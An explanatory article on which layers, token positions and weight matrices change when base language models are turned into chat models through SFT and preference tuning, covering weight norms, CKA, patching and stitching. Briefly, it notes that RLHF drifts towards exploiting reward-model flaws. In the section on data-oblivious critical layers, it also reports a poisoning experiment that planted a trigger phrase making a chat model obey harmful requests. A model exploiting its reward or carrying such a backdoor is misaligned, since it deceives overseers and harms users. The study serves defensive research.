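# Which layers and token positions change most during chat and RLHF tuning

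## What is being compared, and how is a change located?

A base model is a language model after pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. A chat model is the same network after post-training, which is further training on conversations and on judgements of its replies. The two models normally have the same layers and the same number of weights, so researchers with access to both can subtract one set of weights from the other, or run the same text through each and compare the values computed inside them. Most published comparisons use open-weight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The weights of the largest commercial systems are not public.

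Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates how base and chat models differ with the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, since a list of questions is plausible text. A chat model answers that the capital is Paris. Locating the change that produces this difference means finding the layers of the network and the tokens of the text where it occurs.

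### The stages between a base model and a chat model

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), also known as instruction tuning. Developers train the model on example conversations with the same next-token objective as in pretraining. Lambert explains that they normally mask the prompt, so that only the reply tokens count towards the loss and the model does not learn to predict what users write.

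Preference tuning comes next in the classic recipe. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two replies, developers fit a reward model to those choices, and the language model then writes replies of its own and learns to write ones that score higher. Left alone, this process drifts towards replies that exploit flaws in the reward model, so developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

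$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model at the start of this stage, typically the SFT model rather than the base model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse replies, without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) still uses reinforcement learning but takes the reward from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a maths problem is correct.

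Released chat models mostly combine several of these. Lambert describes Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe that runs SFT on about a million examples, then preference tuning on about a million pairs, then RLVR on about ten thousand prompts. DeepSeek R1 alternates two rounds of supervised training with two of reinforcement learning. Several recipes from 2026 train specialist models and then distil them into one. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) surveys older open releases and lists the Llama 2 and 3, Gemma and Qwen chat models all as SFT followed by some form of preference tuning.

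A base-to-chat difference is therefore the sum of all the changes between two checkpoints, and nobody can attribute it to one stage from those checkpoints alone. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, links the large weight changes in Llama 3.2 to heavier RLHF, but acknowledges that the compared models also differ in architecture and data. Separating the stages requires a checkpoint from after each one, and few developers publish those. Of the six base models that Laubrock (2026) studied in *Represented but misread*, three came with such a series: OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5. OLMo 3 also has a branch in which reinforcement learning starts from the base model without SFT.

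### Layers, positions and the residual stream

A transformer, the architecture of all these models, holds one vector for every token position. This vector is the residual stream at that position. It starts as an embedding of the token, and each layer adds to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update at layer $l$ and position $i$ in two steps (leaving out normalisation):

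$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The second step, a small feed-forward network (MLP), works on each position separately. Information moves between positions only through attention, which at position $i$ can use only positions 1 to $i$. Position 19, for example, can't draw on position 20. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at position $i$ into probabilities for the token at position $i+1$.

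Models differ in their number of layers, so a layer's depth is easier to compare as a fraction of the network, with 0 at the input and 1 at the output. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 24 of 48 are both at depth 0.5.

### A labelled prompt

Before a chat model receives a user's message, software wraps it in a chat template, a fixed pattern of tokens that marks whose turn it is. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* gives the full prompt for the question "What is Cramer's Rule?" (a method for solving linear equations). The table below labels the token positions in this prompt, with $n$ for the last token of the question. This prompt is the example from here on.

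| Position | Token | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | marker that opens a turn | template token |
| 2 | the word "user" | template token |
| 3 | line break | template token |
| 4 to $n-1$ | What is Cramer's Rule | user message |
| $n$ | ? | user message: last instruction token |
| $n+1$ | marker that closes a turn | post-instruction token |
| $n+2$ | line break | post-instruction token |
| $n+3$ | marker that opens a turn | post-instruction token |
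| $n+4$ | the word "model" | post-instruction token |
| $n+5$ | line break | post-instruction token, end of the prompt |
| $n+6$ | first word or word piece of the answer | first reply token |

Many templates also begin with a beginning-of-sequence token, which the table leaves out. The markers vary between model families. Llama 3 uses its own markers to close the user's turn and open the assistant's, and Llama 2 has only a closing instruction tag between the message and the reply. The example applies to Gemma 3 and earlier, because Gemma 4 uses new turn markers, described in Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*.

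Two positions in the table matter more than the rest. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compare the last instruction token ($n$) with the last post-instruction token ($n+5$). At both, the model can draw on the whole question. The only difference is that at $n+5$ it has also processed five template tokens, which are the same in every conversation. Attention runs only backwards, so those five tokens cannot affect the state at the question mark ($n$).

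It is easy to be off by one position here, because the probabilities for the first reply token are computed from the residual stream at $n+5$, the final line break of the template. A finding about "the first reply token" and a finding about "the last template token" can therefore describe the same computation, one in terms of its output and the other in terms of the internal state. Likewise, with SFT masking, the first position whose prediction counts towards the loss in a single-turn example is $n+5$. Training can still change the states at the question, but only because later positions use them or because the same weights operate at every position.

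The choice of prompt also affects the comparison. Lambert notes that a pretrained model has learned only a few special tokens, such as those for the beginning and end of a text. If a researcher feeds the full Gemma prompt to both models, a difference at the turn markers may partly reflect the base model's lack of training on them. Laubrock's main contrasts avoid this by giving both checkpoints the same plain-text prompt. But that prompt has no turn markers, so it can't be used to study what the chat model does at them.

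### Comparing weights

The most direct method subtracts the weights. The usual yardstick is the Frobenius norm, written $\|W\|_F$: square every entry of a matrix, add up the squares, take the root. For the absolute change in a layer, Zhao, Gong and colleagues combine the norms of the differences over the layer's four attention matrices:

$$\Delta W^{(l)} = \sqrt{\sum_{W} \big\| W_{\mathrm{tuned}} - W_{\mathrm{base}} \big\|_F^2}$$

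The feed-forward matrices do not enter this sum, although they too change in post-training. For the relative change, Wang divides each difference by the size of the original matrix and averages over all $K$ weight matrices and vectors in the layer:

$$\epsilon^{(l)} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\big\| W_{k,\mathrm{base}} - W_{k,\mathrm{tuned}} \big\|_F}{\big\| W_{k,\mathrm{base}} \big\|_F}$$

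Absolute and relative measures of change can rank the same two layers in opposite order. Suppose layer A has a base norm of 100 and changes by 2.0, while layer B has a base norm of 40 and changes by 1.2. Layer A changed more in absolute terms, but layer B changed more relative to its base norm (3% against 2%). Both rankings are valid, but in a model whose base norms grow with depth, an absolute measure will tend to rank later layers higher even if every layer has changed by the same percentage.

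Relative change can be calculated in more than one way. Wang averages ratios, so a short normalisation vector counts as much as a matrix with millions of entries. In *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026) pool all the weights of a layer into one ratio. For a layer with a large matrix (norm 100, change 1) and a small vector (norm 2, change 0.2), the average of the two ratios is 5.5% and the pooled ratio is about 1.0%.

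Post-training makes small changes to nearly every weight tensor. Across eight base and chat pairs of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, Wang found mean relative weight changes from 0.6% in Mistral-7B-v0.3 to 15.6% in Llama-3.2-1B, with Gemma-2-2B at 4.9% over its 26 layers. None of the 291 weight tensors in Llama-3.1-8B stayed identical, and only two of 339 did in Qwen2.5-7B. Because post-training rarely leaves a layer unchanged, any claim about where the weights changed is about how much each layer changed.

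Weight norms also don't track function closely. Wang multiplied the channels of a normalisation layer by random factors between 0.5 and 2 and divided the matching columns of the next matrices by the same factors. The two operations cancel, so the network computes exactly what it did before, yet the measured relative change in the attention weights rose by a factor of 7 to 23. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a rescaling by accident, but the experiment shows that a large norm doesn't prove a large effect. Weight differences also have no token position, because the same matrices operate at every token. Comparing weights can therefore rank layers, but it can't distinguish a change at the question mark from a change at the template.

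### Comparing activations

The alternative is to run one text through both models and compare the residual streams. With $h_b$ and $h_c$ for the base and chat vectors at the same layer and position, cosine similarity is

$$\cos(h_b, h_c) = \frac{h_b \cdot h_c}{\|h_b\|\,\|h_c\|}$$

which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Length drops out. If chat tuning doubled a vector without turning it, the cosine would stay at 1. That matters in practice, because Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, observed larger activation norms in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B than in its base version. (Their main tool, the crosscoder, is a sparse dictionary of features learned from both models' activations at once.)

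Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares arrangements of vectors, not single ones. Take $N$ inputs and stack their vectors into a matrix $H$ for each model. The product $K = HH^{\top}$ then holds the similarity of every input to every other input. After centring, which removes the mean and gives $\tilde{K}$, CKA measures how well the two tables of similarities agree:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde{K}_b \tilde{K}_c)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(\tilde{K}_b^2)\;\mathrm{tr}(\tilde{K}_c^2)}}$$

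The score falls if two inputs lie close together in the base model but far apart in the chat model. If post-training only rotates the whole space, the score stays at 1, whereas cosine similarity would drop.

Weight measures and activation measures can disagree even more sharply. Lee and colleagues used CKA to place each layer on an axis that summarises how its representations relate to those elsewhere in the same model, then measured how far each layer moved along the axis after tuning. In twelve comparisons of base models with their chat or reasoning versions, across six sets of models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the median rank correlation between this movement and the relative weight change was −0.014, so weight change was practically no help in predicting which layers moved most. Their activation measure is unusual, so the figure should not be taken to represent all such measures,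 but it shows that a claim about which layers "changed most" needs to name the measure used.

Averaging over tokens creates a further problem, because it hides where a difference occurs. Zhao, Gong and colleagues average the activations over all the tokens of each text before computing their CKA and cosine curves. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and every base vector is the same unit vector $e_1$. In one chat model, 95 positions are unchanged and the five post-instruction tokens have turned to $e_2$, at a right angle to $e_1$. In another, every position has shifted slightly, to $0.95\,e_1 + 0.05\,e_2$. Both chat models have the same average vector, and its cosine with the base average is 0.9986. A reader who saw only that number would conclude that almost nothing had changed, but in the first model the state from which the reply begins is orthogonal to the base model's. The longer the prompt,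 the less a difference at a handful of tokens affects the average. Comparing position by position avoids the problem but produces many more numbers to report.

### Comparing outputs

Both models assign a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are at position $t$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_c \,\|\, p_b)_t = \sum_{v} p_c(v \mid x_{\le t}) \,\log \frac{p_c(v \mid x_{\le t})}{p_b(v \mid x_{\le t})}$$

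The sum runs over the vocabulary, and $x_{\le t}$ is the text up to and including position $t$. The divergence is zero when the models agree completely. If the chat model gives 90% to one opening word at $n+5$ and the base model gives it 1%, the divergence is about 3.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), treating all other words as a single outcome. With the two models swapped, it is about 2.2 nats, so a paper has to specify the direction.

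To compare two models at positions inside the reply, both must read the same reply, otherwise each would be continuing a different text. Researchers therefore fix one reply, often the chat model's own, and score it under both models. This shows change by token but not by layer, the reverse of a weight comparison. The RLHF objective also includes a KL divergence penalty, which by design limits this kind of change relative to the model RLHF started from, while SFT as described above has no such term.

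### Exchanging parts between models

All the measures so far give only the size of a difference. Testing whether that difference affects behaviour requires moving part of one model's computation into the other.

In activation patching, a researcher runs a donor model on a prompt and stores its residual stream. The recipient model then runs on the same prompt, and at layer $k$ the researcher overwrites its states at a chosen set of positions $S$:

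$$x_t^{(k)}(\text{recipient}) \leftarrow x_t^{(k)}(\text{donor}) \quad \text{for } t \in S$$

The recipient's own layers do the rest. For any score $m$ of the model's behaviour, the share of the difference that the patch carries over is

$$\text{share} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{recipient}}}$$

If the recipient scores 1.0, the donor 3.0 and the patched model 2.5, the patch has transferred 75% of the difference. In the standing example, $S$ could be the question, the five post-instruction tokens, or position $n+5$ alone. Repeating the patch at different layers shows how the effect varies by layer and position. Shares can also fall below 0% or above 100%, which Laubrock interprets as hybrids outside the range of the two original models.

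Model stitching exchanges whole blocks of layers. It runs the embedding and the first $\ell$ layers of one checkpoint and passes the result to the remaining layers of another:

$$f_{\text{stitched}}(x) = f^{B}_{\ell+1 \ldots L}\big(f^{A}_{1 \ldots \ell}(x)\big)$$

As Laubrock points out, stitching amounts to patching the residual stream at every position at once, so it can show at which depth a change occurs but not at which token position. Some researchers run all four combinations of lower and upper halves. Stitching works without an adapter between the halves only because both checkpoints come from the same pretrained weights and still represent things in much the same way. Laubrock tested that assumption by moving the junction to the bottom and top of the network, where the hybrid should behave like one of the two original models. The test used $d'$, which measures how well a model's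 answers separate two classes of text and is zero at chance. In 15 of 16 cases, the hybrid's $d'$ was within 0.05 of the unstitched model's.

Patching results are easy to misread because information moves between positions from layer to layer. By layer 20 of 32, the recipient's later positions have already drawn on its own version of the question in nineteen layers. Overwriting the question's activations at layer 20 may therefore do nothing, even if the donor's different processing of the question was decisive in earlier layers. It is just as easy to attribute a change to the patched position when it arose elsewhere. A patch at $n+5$ near the top of the network will transfer nearly the whole difference in the first reply token, whatever its origin, because everything that determines that token must pass through that position.

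## Do later layers change more than earlier ones?

In most published comparisons, later layers change more than earlier ones. When researchers run the same text through a model before and after fine-tuning, the activations usually differ little in the early layers and most near the output. The rate of increase varies a great deal, and in some models the largest change is in the middle layers. Larger activation differences in later layers also don't prove that training altered those layers more, because the residual stream carries forward differences from earlier layers.

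### OLMo 2 and Mistral after SFT

Zhao, Gong and colleagues measured the slope in five base models and their SFT versions: OLMo 2 with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B-v0.1. They chose these families to study SFT without preference tuning. For OLMo 2, the main text refers to SFT checkpoints, but an appendix table lists the Instruct release, a later checkpoint, as pure SFT. They ran both versions of each model on up to 1,000 examples from each of seven datasets, including encyclopedia text, maths and coding problems, and chat prompts.

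In OLMo2-32B, which has 64 layers, the CKA between the base and SFT versions stays above 0.98 until about layer 56, then drops to about 0.94 in the last layer. Cosine similarity shows the same pattern. The mean shift, the distance between the average base vector and the average SFT vector, was measured over 40 layers. It stays below 1.0 for the first 35 and passes 12 in the last five.

A CKA of 0.94 in the last layer means that the SFT model still arranges the texts much as the base model does, although averaging over all tokens may hide larger differences at a few positions. The mean shift suggests a much larger change, but part of this is because the distance isn't divided by vector length, and both models' activations grow very large in the last fifth of the network. Cosine similarity and CKA don't depend on the overall scale of the activations, so their decline is better evidence that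 later layers change more.

The last fifth of the network is also unusual before any tuning. The effective rank, an estimate of how many independent directions the activations use, drops sharply there in both base and SFT models. Zhao, Gong and colleagues also tried to predict the next token directly from each intermediate layer. In OLMo2-32B, accuracy was below 5% for the first 50 layers, then rose to over 60% on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge) within the last 14. The differences between the base and SFT models are therefore concentrated in the part of the network that turns an internal state into a next-token prediction, which is unsurprising because SFT trains that prediction.

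The evidence from weights is more limited. Weight changes were measured by fine-tuning the models again on a separate task dataset, not by subtracting the base checkpoint from the SFT checkpoint. In OLMo2-13B, the change is about 0.05 in the early layers, rises after the midpoint and exceeds 0.10 in the last layer. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) also found larger weight changes towards the output. The OLMo2-13B curve uses the absolute, attention-only norm described earlier, so it doesn't show relative change or changes in the feed-forward matrices. The reported correlation between weight change and base-to-SFT cosine similarity across the layers of OLMo2-13B is −0.79, but any two curves that bend in the same layers will correlate strongly, whether or not one causes the other.

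### Swapping blocks and training them separately

Zhao, Gong and colleagues also swapped blocks of layers between the two versions of a model and tested the hybrids. In OLMo2-13B on MMLU, swapping the first fifth of the layers lowered accuracy by 0.001, swapping the last fifth lowered it by 0.002, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.003. The researchers acknowledge that these effects are small but point to a similar inverted-U pattern across datasets and models. However, a change of 0.001 is one question in a thousand, which is too small to rank the blocks by. MMLU also mostly tests knowledge from pretraining, so a block could be essential to chat behaviour and barely affect the score.

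Their training experiment produced larger effects. It used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added beside them. The authors divided each model into five equal segments and added LoRA matrices to some or all of them, with nearly the same number of trainable parameters each time. The scores below are accuracies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

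| Model | LoRA in all layers | LoRA in the best segments | Which segments, counted from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 0.28 | 0.375 | second |
| OLMo2-13B | 0.27 | 0.30 | second to fourth |
| OLMo2-32B | 0.29 | 0.32 | second and third |

Training only the first fifth of the layers gave 0.22 in the 13B model and 0.25 in the 32B model. In OLMo2-1B, training only the last fifth gave 0.135, while LoRA in all layers gave 0.19. When OLMo2-13B was divided more finely, into ten segments, and tested on toxicity classification, the fifth segment scored highest (0.477) and the tenth lowest (0.382). The paper describes the best-scoring block in the 7B model as upper-middle, but in its own notation the block covers depths 0.2 to 0.4, in the lower half of the network.

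The last layers diverge most after ordinary SFT, yet they are a poor place to put a limited number of new parameters. These findings are compatible because how much a layer diverges is different from how useful it is to add parameters there. The LoRA runs also trained for maths and classification tasks rather than for conversation.

### The text decides what a comparison can detect

Both models have to read something, and the choice of text can make the late-layer difference appear or nearly vanish. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-9B on two kinds of text. For every text $x$ in a set $D$, they took the activation at the last token and found the $k = 10$ other texts with the most similar activations. They did this in both models and counted the neighbours in common:

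$$m = \frac{1}{k\,|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \big|\, N_b(x) \cap N_c(x) \,\big|$$

Here $N_b(x)$ and $N_c(x)$ are the sets of ten nearest neighbours of $x$ in the base and chat models. The score is 1 if the two sets are always the same. With 2,048 texts, neighbours picked at random would give a score of about 0.005.

Corresponding layers of the two models agreed strongly at all depths on web text, which was mostly news articles. The later layers agreed much less on prompts from IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions. Both comparisons used the same weights, so the difference came from the text. Testing on the web text alone would have suggested that chat tuning hardly affected the late layers.

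Wolfram and Schein suggest that instruction tuning may target functions of the later layers, while early layers parse the input in a way that both models need. They also suggest that Google may have trained only the later layers, but that fits poorly with Wang's finding that post-training changed nearly every weight tensor in other model families. The choice of the last token probably matters too. At the end of a news article, both models are about to continue the article. At the end of an instruction, the chat model is about to answer, while the base model may be about to write another instruction.

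The measured change can also depend on who wrote the text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compared the directions in which an 80-layer base model and its chat version represent features such as the entropy of the incoming token. When the chat model read text it had not written, its directions mostly agreed with the base model's, with cosines of 0.33 to 0.74 for all features but one. On its own generations, every cosine was negative, from −0.06 to −0.38. A comparison on fixed web text would not show this reversal.

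The training recipe also affects the size of the difference. In a 64-layer model, *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) found that the chat version had a mean similarity to the base model of 0.966 on questions and 0.976 on answers. A distilled version, trained to imitate another model, was much less similar to the base model (0.808 and 0.892). All the post-trained versions differed from the base model more on questions than on answers.

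### The gradient explanation

Zhao, Gong and colleagues suggest a simple cause for the slope: the training signal is strongest at the output and weakens on its way back through the network. The chain rule shows what this would involve. With $f_l$ for what layer $l$ adds to the residual stream, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss and $L$ for the number of layers, the gradient for the layer's weights $\theta_l$ is

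$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_l} = \Big(\frac{\partial f_l}{\partial \theta_l}\Big)^{\!\top} (I + J_{l+1})^{\top} \cdots (I + J_L)^{\top}\; \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x^{(L+1)}}$$

where $J_j$ describes how the output of $f_j$ responds to small changes in its input. The last layer receives the signal directly. In a 32-layer model, the signal for the first layer has to pass through 31 factors, and if these shrink it, the first layer gets a small gradient. But the residual connection contributes the identity matrix $I$ to every factor, which lets the signal through at full strength, so shrinkage isn't guaranteed.

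The gradient profile also depends on the training data. *What Happened in LLMs Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking* (2024) found fairly even gradient norms across layers when the training replies contained detailed reasoning steps. Replies without those steps produced larger gradients that fluctuated from layer to layer. This difference appeared for reasoning tasks but not for learning facts.

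A small gradient doesn't necessarily produce a small weight change, either. AdamW, a common optimiser for fine-tuning, divides each weight's average gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's magnitude. If every gradient in a layer were half as large throughout training, the division would largely cancel the difference. Layers still differ in how consistent their gradients are from batch to batch and in how large each step is relative to the weights it changes. Testing whether unequal steps cause the slope would require making the steps equal across layers.

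### Billa's equal-step control

Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, did this as part of a series of 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models with 125 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The runs used sentences from Wikipedia and either pretraining objectives, such as next-token prediction (causal language modelling), or contrastive objectives, which train a model to give matching inputs similar representations. None included instruction tuning or RLHF, so they are evidence about the cause of the slope in fine-tuning generally rather than chat tuning specifically.

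For each run, Billa recorded activations at seven depths, from 0.10 to 1.00, on 290 short texts before and after training. After centring and scaling the two sets of activations, $X$ and $Y$, he rotated one to fit the other as closely as possible and measured the remaining gap:

$$\Delta_P = \min_{R}\, \| X - YR \|_F$$

This measure, the Procrustes distance, is 0 if rotating one set makes it match the other and about 1.41 if the two sets are unrelated. A positive slope in a straight line fitted to the seven distances means that the change tends to increase towards the output.

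The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs without the control. This is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the five training conditions favour a positive slope by design. In 38 runs the lower half of the layers stayed frozen, and in another 38 the learning rate fell by 5% per layer towards the input. The slope was still positive in 113 of the other 114 runs, which had no such built-in bias.

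A straight-line fit can also hide how change varies with depth. When Billa trained Pythia-160m on a contrastive task, the distance rose from 0.13 at depth 0.10 to 1.18 at depth 0.40, stayed near that level, then fell to 0.57 at the output. This run counts as having a clear positive slope (0.418), although the output changed only about half as much as the middle.

The equal-step control changes the training procedure as follows:

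1. Before each optimiser step, store a copy of the weights.
2. Let AdamW make its normal update, and call the resulting change in layer $l$ $\Delta W_l$.
3. Rescale that change so that its norm is exactly 0.1% of the norm of the layer's weights ($\tau = 0.001$), keeping its direction:

$$W_l \leftarrow W_l^{\text{old}} + \tau\, \frac{\| W_l^{\text{old}} \|}{\| \Delta W_l \|}\, \Delta W_l$$

4. Continue to the next batch. After training, measure the activations and fit the slope as before.

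If two layers each have a weight norm of 100, and AdamW proposes a change of 0.02 in the lower one and 0.5 in the upper one, both now move by 0.1 instead. If unequal steps alone caused the slope, it should disappear.

The results for causal language modelling, the objective closest to SFT, are mixed. In a sequential block, the feed-forward part reads the output of the attention part. In a parallel block, both read the same residual stream and the model adds their outputs.

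| Model | Block type | Slope, standard training | Slope, equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| OPT-1.3B | sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

In the small models, the slope gets steeper with sequential blocks and weakens or disappears with parallel ones. Above a billion parameters the order reverses, so block type can't be the full explanation. Billa compares only two model families at two sizes each and does not claim to know how the trend continues. One of the two variants of contrastive training also lost its positive slope in all four small decoder models. Billa attributes this to near-zero gradients in the early layers, which the control scales up into large steps made mostly of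 noise.

Pythia-160m has a slope of zero, but its middle layers changed most. With equal steps, the distance rises from 0.37 at depth 0.10 to 0.96 at depth 0.40, then falls to 0.48 at the output. In GPT-2, nearly the entire slope comes from the last measured layer, where the distance jumps from 0.31 to 1.07. A line through the first six depths has a slope of only about 0.11.

The control also adds change as well as redistributing it. Billa chose the 0.1% step so that the total change would be comparable to that of standard training, but in Pythia-160m the distance at depth 0.40 grew more than tenfold, from 0.09 to 0.96. The control moves every layer by the same relative amount at every step, even if the layer's gradient is mostly noise. A collapsed slope may therefore partly reflect damage to early layers that normal training would have barely changed. The safest conclusion is that unequal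 steps account for the slope in some models but not in others.

Billa also used gradients at the start of training to measure how far each objective lies from the model's pretraining objective. More distant objectives tended to produce steeper slopes, with a positive rank correlation in eight of nine models. SFT keeps the next-token loss of pretraining, while DPO and RLHF replace it. Preference tuning might therefore produce steeper slopes than SFT, but Billa's runs did not include DPO or RLHF.

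### Differences accumulate in the residual stream

Equal steps don't remove another reason for a rising curve. Layers pass their differences on. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, writes this as an exact recursion. Let $F_l$ and $F'_l$ be layer $l$ before and after training, $x_l$ its original input, and $E_l$ the difference that already exists in that input. The difference in the output is then

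$$E_{l+1} = \underbrace{F'_l(x_l) - F_l(x_l)}_{\text{created in layer } l} \;+\; \underbrace{F'_l(x_l + E_l) - F'_l(x_l)}_{\text{carried in from below}}$$

In a residual layer the carried part contains $E_l$ itself, plus whatever the layer does in reaction to its altered input. Suppose every layer creates a new difference of length 1 and does not react to the old ones. If the new differences all point the same way, the total is 4 after four layers and 36 after thirty-six. If they are at right angles to each other, it is 2 and then 6. The curve rises in both cases, although every layer changed by the same amount. (A relative measure would rise more slowly, because the residual stream itself usually gets longer with depth.)

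In one of Wu's experiments, activations changed most in the later layers even though those layers' weights did not change. The model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, has 48 layers and a large lookup table that the second layer reads. Wu froze all transformer weights and trained only entries of this table, on word inflection in seven languages. He then measured how far the activations at the last prompt token of unrelated maths problems had moved, relative to their original size. The difference was 0% at layer 1, 8.6% at layer 24, 34.5% at layer 36 and 36.4% at layer 48. The experiment involved continual training on narrow tasks and an unusual architecture, but in chat models, too, activations can differ most in layers whose weights are identical.

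A sudden drop in similarity, like the one after layer 56 in OLMo2-32B, may not require large weight changes in those layers, even though steady accumulation would produce a more gradual change. The difference in Wu's frozen model quadrupled between layers 24 and 36, where no weights changed. Frozen layers can amplify a small difference that reaches them, or cancel it. When Wu trained a single LoRA adapter in all layers, the difference peaked at 139% in layer 36 and fell to 100% by layer 48.

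Some of the slopes that survive Billa's control may also come from accumulation. The control equalises only how far each layer's weights move, and the differences still add up on the way to the output. Billa instead attributes these slopes to depth structure intrinsic to the model. The hump in Pythia-160m shows that accumulation doesn't always dominate.

Isolating the change one layer created requires giving its old and new versions the same input, which neither the OLMo 2 curves nor the Gemma comparison does. Comparing each layer's weight matrices directly avoids this problem. Exchanging layers between checkpoints also avoids it, because the exchanged layers receive the same input as the ones they replace.

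### Layers that shift whatever the tuning data

Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, used such an exchange to test whether the affected layers depend on the training data. They fine-tuned each of five chat models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, separately on five datasets covering general instructions, maths and question answering. In every tuned model, they restored a few neighbouring layers at a time to their state before fine-tuning and recorded the loss on test examples. A high loss means the new behaviour relied on the changes in those layers.

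The ranking of layers was similar across datasets, with a mean rank correlation between pairs of datasets ranging from 0.61 for Phi-3-mini to 0.87 for Llama-2-13B-Chat. This suggests that the layers fine-tuning relies on depend considerably on the model.

Liu and colleagues could also predict the ranking before any tuning. They computed the CKA between each layer and its neighbours within the same model, where a low value means the representation is changing quickly. The layers with low values were the ones that fine-tuning relied on, with rank correlations between −0.51 and −0.97 across the five models and five datasets. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, these layers lie between layers 8 and 14, at a relative depth of roughly 0.25 to 0.44, and the representation changes little after layer 15.

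Two interventions support the identification. The first showed that training only the five layers with the lowest CKA reduced the loss faster than training only the five with the highest. The second was to fine-tune Llama-2-7B-Chat on poisoned data that taught it to obey harmful requests containing a trigger phrase. The attack succeeded in 35% of cases when all layers could change, in 17.7% with the five highest-CKA layers frozen, and in 9% with the five lowest-CKA layers frozen.

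However, all five models had already been chat-tuned, and the prediction failed for the study's one base model, Llama-2-7B, where the correlations were between −0.31 and 0.15. The method can therefore indicate where further fine-tuning of a chat model will take effect, but not where the original step from base to chat model did. The loss in these exchanges also measures how much the tuned model depends on a change, and that dependence may be large even if the change is small.

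A model can learn different things in the same layers when it relies on them for different tasks. *RECALL* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on different tasks and found that their cosine similarity was high in the early layers and declined in the deeper ones. Models trained for sentiment classification and reading comprehension stayed fairly close in the middle and upper layers, while models trained for less similar tasks diverged more.

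## Which weights do preference tuning and reinforcement learning change?

Supervised fine-tuning changes most of a model's stored weights. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning usually leave between a third and nine-tenths of them unchanged, and the recorded changes are spread across all layers. Part of this difference arises because the 16-bit numbers in released models can't record very small changes. Most of the reinforcement learning evidence comes from models trained on maths and code, and there is very little on RLHF itself.

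### Attention or feed-forward matrices?

Comparisons of base and chat models conflict on which kind of matrix changes. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) subtracted the weights of Qwen2.5-7B from those of its chat version and discarded differences below a "salience floor". The remaining differences were all in the attention matrices (the query, key, value and output projections). Liu, Li and Wu suggest that RLHF trained attention to route signals through feed-forward neurons that the base model already had.

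Wang's count for Qwen2.5-7B, described earlier, suggests broader change, since only two of the 339 weight tensors stayed identical. The model has 84 feed-forward matrices, three in each of its 28 layers, so post-training must have changed at least 82 of them.

The two findings are compatible if the feed-forward changes are small, because Wang's count includes changes of any size. Liu, Li and Wu don't give the value of their floor, so it is unclear how small the discarded changes were. Feed-forward blocks also have far more weights than attention blocks, which affects some measures but not others. Suppose a layer has 30 million attention weights and 200 million feed-forward weights, roughly the proportions in Qwen2.5-7B, and that every attention weight changes by 0.0002 and every feed-forward weight by 0.0001.

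| Measure | Attention | Feed-forward | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average change per weight | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | attention |
| Weights that change by more than 0.00015 | 30 million | 0 | attention |
| Frobenius norm of the change | 1.10 | 1.41 | feed-forward |

With the floor at 0.00015, all visible change is in attention, but the feed-forward block changes more in total. Dividing the changes by the norms of the base weights could make attention's change the larger one again.

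The Qwen2.5-7B result therefore shows that the changes large enough to pass the floor were in attention. The feed-forward matrices may also have changed, but by amounts below the floor. The result comes from a single pair of models, and comparing a base model with its chat version can't isolate RLHF as the cause.

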